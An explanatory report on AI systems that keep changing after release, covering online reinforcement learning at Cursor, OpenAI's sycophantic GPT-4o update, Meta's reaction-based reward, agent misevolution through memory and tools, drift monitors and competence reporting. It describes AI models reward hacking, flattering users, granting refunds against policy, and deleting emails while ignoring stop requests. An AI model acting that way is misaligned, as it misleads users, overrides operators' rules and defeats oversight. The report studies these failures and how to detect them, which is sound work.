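Bansal and colleagues could count new errors because every object in their game had a right answer, but much of what people ask of a chatbot or a coding assistant has no single right answer. There are many good ways to word a difficult email, and often only the person who asked can judge which is best. Some developers therefore train their products on users' reactions, such as pressing a thumbs-up button or keeping or deleting a piece of code. They retrain these products periodically, in some cases several times a day.

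### How a reaction becomes a reward

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. It displays the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains the feature by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The training runs in a loop:

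1. The current version handles users' requests, more than 400 million a day by Cursor's count, and Cursor records which suggestions people accept.
2. Cursor converts each outcome into a reward, which is a number.
3. Training uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. Cursor installs the new version, and its users' reactions supply the data for the next round.

In the third step, each recorded action changes the weights by

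(learning rate) × (reward) × (slope of the log-probability of that action).

A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing. The formula holds only for actions taken by the version now in training. Once the weights change, the old data are out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can take another training step. In 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The training method therefore requires frequent changes to the product, and Cursor could not save them up for a release every few months.

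### A small choice in the reward

Jain gives a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, a suggestion that users accept with probability p earns p − 0.25 on average. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion when p is above 25% and otherwise show nothing. If the rewards for acceptance and rejection are 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the average is p − 0.5 and the threshold becomes 50%. A suggestion that users accept 40% of the time earns an average of 0.15 under the first set of rewards and −0.1 under the second. In general, if acceptance earns a and rejection earns −b, the threshold is b/(a + b).

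If a programmer's editor switched from the first reward to the second, the programmer would no longer see any suggestion with a 25% to 50% chance of acceptance. The two versions could be equally good at predicting code.

Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. An earlier design made the threshold easier to find. Jain reports that a programmer who examined GitHub Copilot in 2022 found a separate filter that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Engineers can read and change that number, but Tab's threshold exists only in the effect of its weights, so they have to infer it from when the model makes suggestions.

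Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes similar training in an open-source editor, which records a rejection if the user has not pressed Tab within 10 seconds. Suppose 30% of users would accept a suggestion, but a fifth of those users need more than 10 seconds to read it. The recorded acceptance rate is then 24%, and if the threshold for showing a suggestion is 25%, the model learns to withhold one it should have shown. This would probably affect long suggestions most.

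### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million users a week. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it agreed with users and praised them far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

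Almost everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI. The company builds each update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

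As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose training scores each reply by a weighted average of a main reward and a reward from users' thumbs ratings. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

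The flattering reply scores higher than the frank one once thumbs ratings carry more than a third of the weight. If two changes each move 20% of the weight away from the main reward, an engineer who tests them one at a time will find that the frank reply still scores higher, even though the flattering reply scores higher when both changes are in place.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch. Its offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, generally looked good too. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test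 for it in its release process. It decided to launch because the trial users liked the model.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A version that raised its ratings by flattering users would therefore do better on that measure.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), an independent commentator, found that post "relatively thin" and compared the longer one of 2 May to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

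In the second post, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes would have addressed the failure fairly directly, since the testers had noticed something and the company had overruled them.

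OpenAI did not warn users because it expected the change to be subtle. Many noticed anyway, but sycophancy can be hard to recognise. Someone who relied on ChatGPT to find flaws in a business plan would have received praise instead, and might have concluded that the plan was good.

### Meta's test of a single reward

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and so many things changed at once that the thumbs reward may have been only part of the cause. Meta ran a cleaner test and reported the results itself in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on one reward, and randomly assigned Meta AI users to them. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had the same weights in all three. The reward that varied came from a separate model that predicts whether a user will attach a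 heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction, to a reply.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells came from the training data. People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained for Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

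Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The training that produced this increase in Meta's most aggressive version also lowered its helpfulness score by 16%.

The reward model had seemed trustworthy because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions when real users tried them. But developers had not trained those versions to raise that score, so the correlation could not show what would happen once they did. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to decide on releases only alongside other checks. They also suggest counting the Love reward only when a reply scores well on helpfulness, because under a weighted sum a high enough Love reward can make up for an unhelpful answer.

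### Cursor's coding agent

Tab only suggests edits, but Cursor also trains an agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and changes code itself. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours to people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version on its own test suites and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

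At that pace, a programmer could use four or five versions in a day. This comes close to what Hatherley calls continuous updating, although Cursor still installs separate versions. The agent may also change because of how strangers reacted to its work on code this programmer has never seen.

Cursor reports modest gains for Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers cannot tell how reliable the smaller figures are.

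The figures for Tab are larger. Its new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1. Rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54. If the figures are right and people were writing similar code, the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people did not want. Few users would object, though the editor would no longer make suggestions in places where they had come to expect them.

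Composer also learned to earn reward without doing the work, and Jackson and colleagues describe two ways this happened. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which has the same effect on the weights as giving the example a reward of zero. On a task where Composer would probably fail and earn a negative reward, an invalid call was therefore the better option, and Composer learned to make one. Similarly, Tab does best to show nothing when a suggestion will probably earn less than zero. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

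In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and there was no penalty for code it did not write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually discourage them, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. A programmer who received one of these questions would probably have assumed the request was unclear and tried to reword it.

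Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide in live training than in simulations, because people who are trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. But the reward can fail to capture what users want. Users' objections to the broken tool calls had no effect because Cursor was discarding the examples. The argument is stronger for code than for conversation, since a programmer can run the code and see it fail. ChatGPT's trial users had no similar way to check praise, and they liked the flattering version.

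Simulated training has the same weakness. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it reported new reward hacking that arose from artificial practice tasks rather than live users. It found these cases with "agentic monitoring tools", according to The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

### Who noticed, and who was told

Cursor caught the fall in editing because it was already measuring how often Composer edited code. OpenAI had no equivalent measure of sycophancy, so its only evidence before launch was a few testers' impressions, and the problem became clear only after the update had reached everyone. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes users noticing that the model agreed with them even when they expected some pushback. Meta researchers found the change in tone by reading replies and using a classifier for positive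 language, and they warned that this method would miss subtler changes.

Monitoring works for behaviours that someone has thought to count. Neither company could have listed in advance every behaviour it needed to count, which is a good reason for OpenAI to give more weight to testers who simply talk to the model.

Neither company's account describes telling users about the change in behaviour before they encountered it. OpenAI explained the change within days, after the rollback had begun, and Cursor described its two problems in a technical post. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple change log and the option to defer or decline an update. That is reasonable for a product that changes every few months. But if Cursor announced a new version every five hours, users could receive more than 30 notices a week, and hardly anyone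 would read them. Cursor could instead notify users when a measure it already tracks, such as the share of responses that contain an edit, changes by more than a set amount.

Users also discovered, before Cursor disclosed it, that Composer 2 was built on Kimi 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". The discovery concerned the model's origin, not a change in its behaviour, but it suggests that users could not rely on the release announcement to tell them what they were using.

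### Models that go on learning after release

Cursor is unusual. In February, S&P Global (2026) reported that most generative AI systems in service do not update their weights while people use them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes an Anthropic researcher's prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) still described the reasoning models that companies use as needing repeated guidance, like new employees. The start-up profiled in the article sells a remedy, so its founders have an interest in making that claim.

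Researchers disagree about whether models need this kind of learning. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data, the record of their models at work. He also presents the opposing view that a model might learn a job without any change to its weights if its context (the text it can consult at once) could hold six months of work.

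Several groups have proposed ways to use the data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on people's follow-up messages, without ratings or a reward model, and reports better instruction-following on standard tests with no loss of other abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts lessons from error messages and other text that a model encounters in use, and trains them into its weights. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses how broadly a model should apply a lesson, which matters to operators. For example, if a user asks for a shorter reply to an email, the model should not start giving shorter medical advice.

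Most such studies measure one or a few rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models for between two weeks and a year. Each model learned in service, working for a simulated user by day and training every night on its own attempts. In most of the experiments, the model shopped in an imitation online store and took a daily exam scored from 0 to 100. Models that trained only on attempts that had truly succeeded rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work with the help of the user's comments improved at first and then declined. In the year-long experiment, they peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting score by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

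Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from only the user's request and reaction. One version of this judge scored politeness as approval. When a shopper asked for loafers and the shopping model bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five models using this judge learned from one to three such attempts on the first night. By the next day, they had almost stopped buying anything, and they never recovered. A shopper would have had no reason to connect this failure with having said thank you.

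In a second set of experiments, on customer service, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had actually changed their booking. The improved judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but those reactions could not reveal failures the customers didn't know about. Of the attempts the judge accepted as training examples, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

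These models were very small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Kongsilp designed the simulated shopper, so the rates of collapse may not carry over to commercial products. The timing still matters to anyone planning a trial, because a two-week trial would have missed the decline. In the shop, four of the five models with the improved judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the scores of models with the best possible judge. By day 30, they had fallen to between 36 and 44, although the lessons they learned from were still sound, and by day 60 they did no better than models that judged themselves.

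## Agents that change through their own memory and tools

Kongsilp's models changed because they trained on their own attempts every night. An agent with fixed weights can also drift if it can edit its stored notes, its tools (programs it can run) or the order in which it plans, acts and checks its work. These edits can take effect in the next conversation.

### How one refund can change an agent

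*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) traces one form of drift to agents that save well-rated conversations and later retrieve them by similarity of meaning. As an invented example, suppose a shop's agent reads the three most similar past conversations before it answers a customer:

1. A customer demands a refund for headphones bought four months ago. The shop's limit is 30 days, but the customer argues and the agent gives in.
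2. The customer leaves five stars. The agent saves the request, the refund and the rating.
3. Another customer writes that the same headphones sound faint. The search returns the refund and two troubleshooting conversations that earned three stars each.
4. The model reads all three, and the refund looks like the most successful response. It offers one, although the customer only asked for help.
5. This customer also leaves five stars, so the next similar search returns two refunds out of three. After one more, it returns nothing else.

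The shop's manager still expects the agent to apply the 30-day limit. Nobody has changed the policy, and it may still be in the agent's instructions. Customers who get unexpected refunds have no reason to complain.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar. A service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are a coarse measure, but a manager who had watched the agent for 50 rounds would have seen no warning in its behaviour.

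### The routes of misevolution

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself cause unintended harm. They tested for it in changes to the agent's memory, workflow, tools and model weights.

In a test of memory, SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies. It refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code before it had any strategies to read, and 54.4% afterwards. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining cases after the change, about a quarter of the total, the agent neither refused nor did what the attacker wanted.

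A second memory test used 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote memories by hand in which one kind of action had always received good feedback, then gave the agent a query for which that action was wrong. In a medical case, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no unsafe answers without the memories, but an average of 71.8% of their answers were unsafe with them. The test measures how readily a model follows a misleading memory, not how often a deployed agent would acquire one.

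The workflow test used AFlow, a program that rearranges an agent's steps to raise its score on coding problems. After 20 rounds, it had replaced a single attempt with three separate attempts and a step that picks the best. With this seemingly harmless change, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The reason may be that the selection step picks any working answer over a refusal, so the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts were independent, that would happen about 4.8% of the time (0.363³), which is close to the result. They are not fully independent, since some requests are easier to refuse than others.

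| Route | Measure | Before | After | With a corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, SE-Agent | Refused malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, hand-written cases | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow, AFlow | Refused malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The tool test gave agents two similar tasks in a row. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive, then reuse it on an archive containing a file name designed to place a file outside the chosen folder. Across eight models and 25 such pairs, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In some cases the tool was faulty from the start, and in others the agent used a sound tool carelessly. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records,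 where it left ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The main results do not include a comparison with agents that wrote a new tool for the second task, so they do not show how much of the danger comes from reuse.

Agents were also poor at rejecting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples.

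The fourth route changes the model's weights. Several models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. In two models tested every ten training steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. An operator could track a gradual decline like this, whereas the refund agent changed suddenly.

None of the remedies that Shao and colleagues tested fully restored safety. For memory, a prompt told the model to treat past experiences as references and decide independently. For workflow, a prompt asked the selection step to consider safety. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to check outside software before using it worked better, raising refusals from 2.70% to 68.5%. Extra safety training after self-training raised one small model's safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Shao and colleagues also recommend scanning each tool an agent writes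 and checking it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

The fall in refusals shows that lessons from ordinary repair work can alter an agent's behaviour in a very different situation, as training at C altered the two-weight system at A. It is not in itself an operator surprise, because most operators never ask an agent to write malware.

### Is the memory really to blame?

SE-Agent's first test had no memories in the prompt, so the extra text might have distracted the model regardless of its content. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a better control, neutral memories, to study a related problem in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave agents memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set professional tasks where those preferences did not apply. For example, an agent that has noted a user's taste for cheap flights might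 keep fewer backups of a company database. Across eight models, the agents chose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases with personality memories but in only 5% to 12% with neutral ones, so the content of the memories clearly mattered. This drift is hard for an operator to notice because the agent still calls the right tool and only a setting is wrong.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also keeps the model fixed while the agent accumulates experience. *MemEvoBench* (2026) removed the memory instead, and successful attacks dropped substantially. If an agent behaves oddly, an operator can check whether its memory is responsible by running the same case with and without the memory, as long as each run is repeated enough times to allow for chance.

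The measured effect of self-modification on safety failures depends heavily on the choice of tests. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had modified themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unmodified agents failed none. The unmodified agents probably had no failures because the benchmark selects tasks on which self-modification leads to failure. Across the full pool of candidate tests, modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unmodified agents failed 833 (24%). This increase is still worrying, but it is much smaller than the one on the selected tests.

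### The Agent Stability Index

A manager cannot reread every conversation to see whether an agent has changed. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, a single number for monitoring groups of agents that work together. It combines twelve measures in four categories.

| Group | Weight | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of answers to equivalent requests, reasoning steps, match between confidence and accuracy |
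| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, their settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handover, whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, how often people intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results. An agent's first 20 interactions are the baseline. The system reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

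Because of the weights, a serious change in one area can go unreported. If all three tool measures fall to 0 and every other measure stays at 1, the index is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold. Rath's simulated systems started at about 0.94, so the loss of all three tool measures would set off the alarm in those systems, but the loss of two would leave the index at about 0.78. An agent that starts issuing refunds too freely might change little except which tool it uses and the amounts it enters, so its manager would do better to watch the refund rate directly.

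Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Systems that had drifted completed 50.6% of tasks, against 87.3% for stable ones, and needed 0.98 human interventions per task, against 0.31. All these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, although the paper's limitations section describes the data as if they came from financial companies. The figures therefore depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents behave and do not measure how often deployed agents drift. The finding on interventions is also partly circular, because the intervention rate is one of the twelve measures in the index.

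The same caution applies to the three proposed remedies. The most effective single remedy, adding examples of an agent's early behaviour to its prompt, reduced drift by 70.4% in the simulation. Workflows with long-term memory also stayed more stable than those without it. Shao and colleagues found that memory could make agents much less safe, and their evidence deserves more weight because they ran actual models. The two results could both be true, because an agent can behave consistently and still be unsafe.

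### Testing a copy in a sandbox

*Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) proposes testing a copy of a learning agent before the agent's drift does much harm. Its CHANGE framework consists of six capabilities for running agents that learn: contextualize, harmonize, anticipate, negotiate, generate and evolve. The paper's running example is Alice, an imaginary support agent that begins to offer partial refunds and goodwill gestures outside company policy.

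The "anticipate" part monitors Alice's decisions. When it detects possible drift, it creates a copy of her in a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates the live system, and tests the copy on difficult or unfamiliar refund cases. Because agents can answer the same question differently each time, the tests have to explore a range of outcomes. If the copy grants refunds it should not, the operator can remind Alice of the policy, retrain her or step in.

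This would give an operator the most useful kind of warning, a list of specific cases that the agent would now handle differently. But the copy starts only after monitoring has raised a suspicion. An agent that changes after one well-rated refund may show no early signs, and monitoring would then detect the change only from the first improper refunds.

Testing on a regular schedule would avoid this weakness. Every night, the shop could copy the agent and its memory, run the same refund cases on the copy, and compare the answers with the previous night's. Shao and colleagues revealed the collapse in much the same way, using ten test queries. The shop could also hold new memories in the copy until it passed, much like the new functions on the second processor that the Defense Science Board described. The operator must control the refund cases and keep them fixed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*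 (2026) warns that even a complete record of an agent's updates can miss drift, because the agent's criterion for selecting them may have changed too.

The "negotiate" part of CHANGE could cause the drift it is supposed to control. Alice can ask a supervisor for permission to handle a case outside policy, and her authority expands if similar cases keep turning out well. If the shop judges those cases only by whether customers were pleased, generous refunds would earn her the authority to grant more of them. The shop would also need to count the cost of the refunds.

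Biswas and colleagues propose CHANGE in a position paper, which reports no experiment but suggests how simulations could test it. Nobody yet knows how many false alarms it would raise or how accurately a sandbox copy would predict the live agent's behaviour.

### Finding where drift began

An operator who knows that something has gone wrong still has to find the cause. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) is a set of test data for this problem, covering systems in which people, AI agents and automatic controllers share control. It contains 1,918 altered records, each made by inserting one disturbance into a step-by-step record of a simulated household task.

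The five kinds of disturbance are an object that moves or changes unexpectedly, a mistaken observation, a fault in how the agent chooses actions, a new rule, and a human takeover. In one record, a rule locking the fridge takes effect at step 13 but first blocks the agent at step 20, and again at step 23. A detection program has to identify which layer of the system was affected, who or what was responsible, the exact mechanism, and the step where the disturbance began.

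The researchers trained several programs and tested them on 289 altered records. The macro-F1 scores in the table combine how many cases of each category a program finds with how often its labels are right, averaged over the categories. A perfect score is 1. BiLSTM is a neural network that reads each record forwards and backwards.

| Question | Random guessing | Logistic regression | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
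| Which layer? | about 0.20 | 0.702 | 0.758 |
| Who or what was responsible? | about 0.25 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Which mechanism? | about 0.10 | 0.488 | 0.505 |

A similar network located the start of the disturbance to within one step in 52% of records and within three steps in 67%, with an average error of 4.1 steps. Before these tests, Zuniga and colleagues removed one field from the data because it recorded the disturbance directly. One program found the exact starting step 98% of the time with that field and 22% of the time without it.

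These results would help an investigator more than an operator who has to act at once. Zuniga and colleagues included 150 normal records in the test set but report no separate score for distinguishing altered records from normal ones, which is the first thing an operator needs to do. The neural networks also read the whole record, including steps after the disturbance that an operator would not yet have. A live version would have to work from the steps so far, and would probably do worse.

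The programs mainly confused changes in the world with mistaken observations. An operator would look for a moved object in the first case and check a camera in the second. Only faults in the agent's choice of actions resemble behaviour drift, and even these are sudden, artificial errors such as repeated loops. A script plays the part of the human who takes over, and nobody has tested whether the labels would help a real operator.

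### Evidence from agents in real use

There is little field evidence from 2026. The closest match to the refund example comes from Amla (2026), an executive at the technology services company Kyndryl. In his account, a customer persuaded a customer-service agent to grant a refund against company policy, then posted a glowing review. The agent then began to grant refunds more freely. Future Humanism credits IBM with identifying a case like this, and Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises a CNBC report that also mentions one. Amla does not name the company, and none of the three accounts is a technical report. Without the agent's records, outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed its behaviour or it had always been too generous.

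Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described first-hand a different failure. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval before acting. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and she had come to trust it. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

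According to Yue, whose explanation Willison reproduced, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent shortens its earlier history to make room for more text. Her instruction disappeared in the process. This was certainly an operator surprise, but it is a borderline case of behaviour drift because the agent had not learned anything new and the larger inbox was partly a new situation. Keeping the instruction outside the compacted history would have preserved it. Withholding permission to delete until the user approves a list would be a stronger safeguard, because it does not depend on what the agent remembers.

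Investigating such cases requires a record of what was in the agent's memory when it acted. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that kept these records during 23 days of use so that people could later reconstruct its decisions. One short deployment cannot show how often agents drift, and the paper calls its evidence limited. Such records may also matter legally. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements.

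## Telling operators what the system has learned

An operator about to start a mission needs to know how the system will act today and may have ten minutes to find out, whereas an investigator can spend days after a failure studying what the system had learned. The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators a training history, like a service record, but did not specify its contents. Researchers have since developed methods that could supply most of them.

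A training history could take at least four forms, and each answers a different question.

| Form | Operator's question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log of training data and experience | Has it met conditions like today's? | Does not show what it learned from them |
| Statement of present competence by type of situation | How well will it probably do this task in these conditions? | Goes out of date when the system changes |
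| List of changes since the operator last used it | Which of my expectations are now wrong? | Omits changes that nobody looked for |
| Demonstrations of old and new versions acting differently | What will it do differently, and where? | Covers only a few cases |

A new operator has no old habits to correct, so the statement of competence matters most to them. An operator returning from a month's leave needs the list of changes first. A demonstration can then show what a listed change looks like in practice.

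The log is mainly useful to whoever prepares the other three. It can reveal a gap, such as no flights in fog, but past data do not determine what a system will do next, as the two-weight system showed. The experience that changes an agent may also be a single line among thousands, like the refund agent's one well-rated conversation.

### Turning experience into a statement of competence

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a research programme that has since ended. It aimed to develop learning systems that would continuously assess their own performance and report it in a form their human teammates could easily understand. According to DARPA's *CAML*, the systems were also meant to report the conditions in which they had learned each ability.

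At the launch, DARPA gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car tells people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done so fewer than 100 times. The counts help the passenger judge how far to trust the percentages. If the first car was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, its true accuracy is probably below 92%. If the second was right in 98 of 99, its true accuracy is probably above 94%. On these figures, the second car is the better choice despite its shorter record.

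This reasoning assumes that neither car changed during those runs. If the manufacturer replaced the first car's software after 950 runs, only the last 50 show how it behaves now. A long record is more likely to mix several versions, so the count should start again after each significant change.

BAE Systems, a defence company, built a CAML program called MindfuL. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* describes how it works:

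1. During training, MindfuL sorts features of the surroundings into topics such as "dark", "rain" or "shiny".
2. It stores these descriptions together with how well the learning system performed.
3. In use, it describes the current scene by the same topics and compares it with the stored ones.
4. It gives the operator a predicted competence score, and an alert if the scene is unfamiliar.

The comparison uses relative entropy, which adds up p × ln(p/q) over the topics, where p is a topic's share of the new scene and q is its share of past experience. If a system's experience was 70% sun, 20% rain and 10% darkness, a scene with 60% sun, 25% rain and 15% darkness scores about 0.02. A scene with 10% sun, 30% rain and 60% darkness scores about 1.0 and would be a better reason for an alert.

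Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, tested BAE's approach on a neural network that judged distances to obstacles for a simulated car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and dusk, and trained the network on half of them. The program identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected competence. Its performance estimates were 80% accurate when it used only a short summary covering a few combinations of conditions, and 99% accurate with the full detail. Both researchers work for BAE, and their short paper gives few details of the tests.

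The gap between 80% and 99% shows how much can be lost by keeping a record short. Storage is less of a problem, since by BAE's figures MindfuL's memory needs less than 2 terabytes for a year of video that would otherwise fill about 1,700. But an operator can't read 2 terabytes before a flight, and a summary short enough to read may leave out the combination of conditions that matters for that flight.

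MindfuL has a more serious weakness when used with a system that learns in service. It needs access to the learning system only during training, and afterwards reads the same sensor data. If the learning system then changes, the sensor data won't show the change, and MindfuL will keep giving scores for the old behaviour. Planer and Sierchio describe a check that could help. It compares the network's internal activity with the pattern that usually goes with the current conditions, so it would need continued access to the network.

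### A drone that estimates its chance of meeting mission goals

A statement of competence can also cover one particular mission. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, used a method called generalised outcome assessment (GOA), which scores how confident a drone should be of meeting a goal its operator has set. It works as follows:

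1. The computer simulates the mission many times, and records an outcome such as the number of targets visited.
2. It sorts the outcomes into numbered bins, z, from worst to best.
3. The operator chooses z*, the lowest bin that would count as success.
4. The computer adds up the successes and failures, giving more weight to those further from the goal:

U = Σ (z − z* + 1) · P(z), over all bins from z* upwards

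L = Σ (z* − z) · P(z), over all bins below z*

5. The score is GOA = (U − L) / (U + L).

P(z) is the share of simulated missions that ended in bin z. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the operator sees it as a label from "very bad" to "very good".

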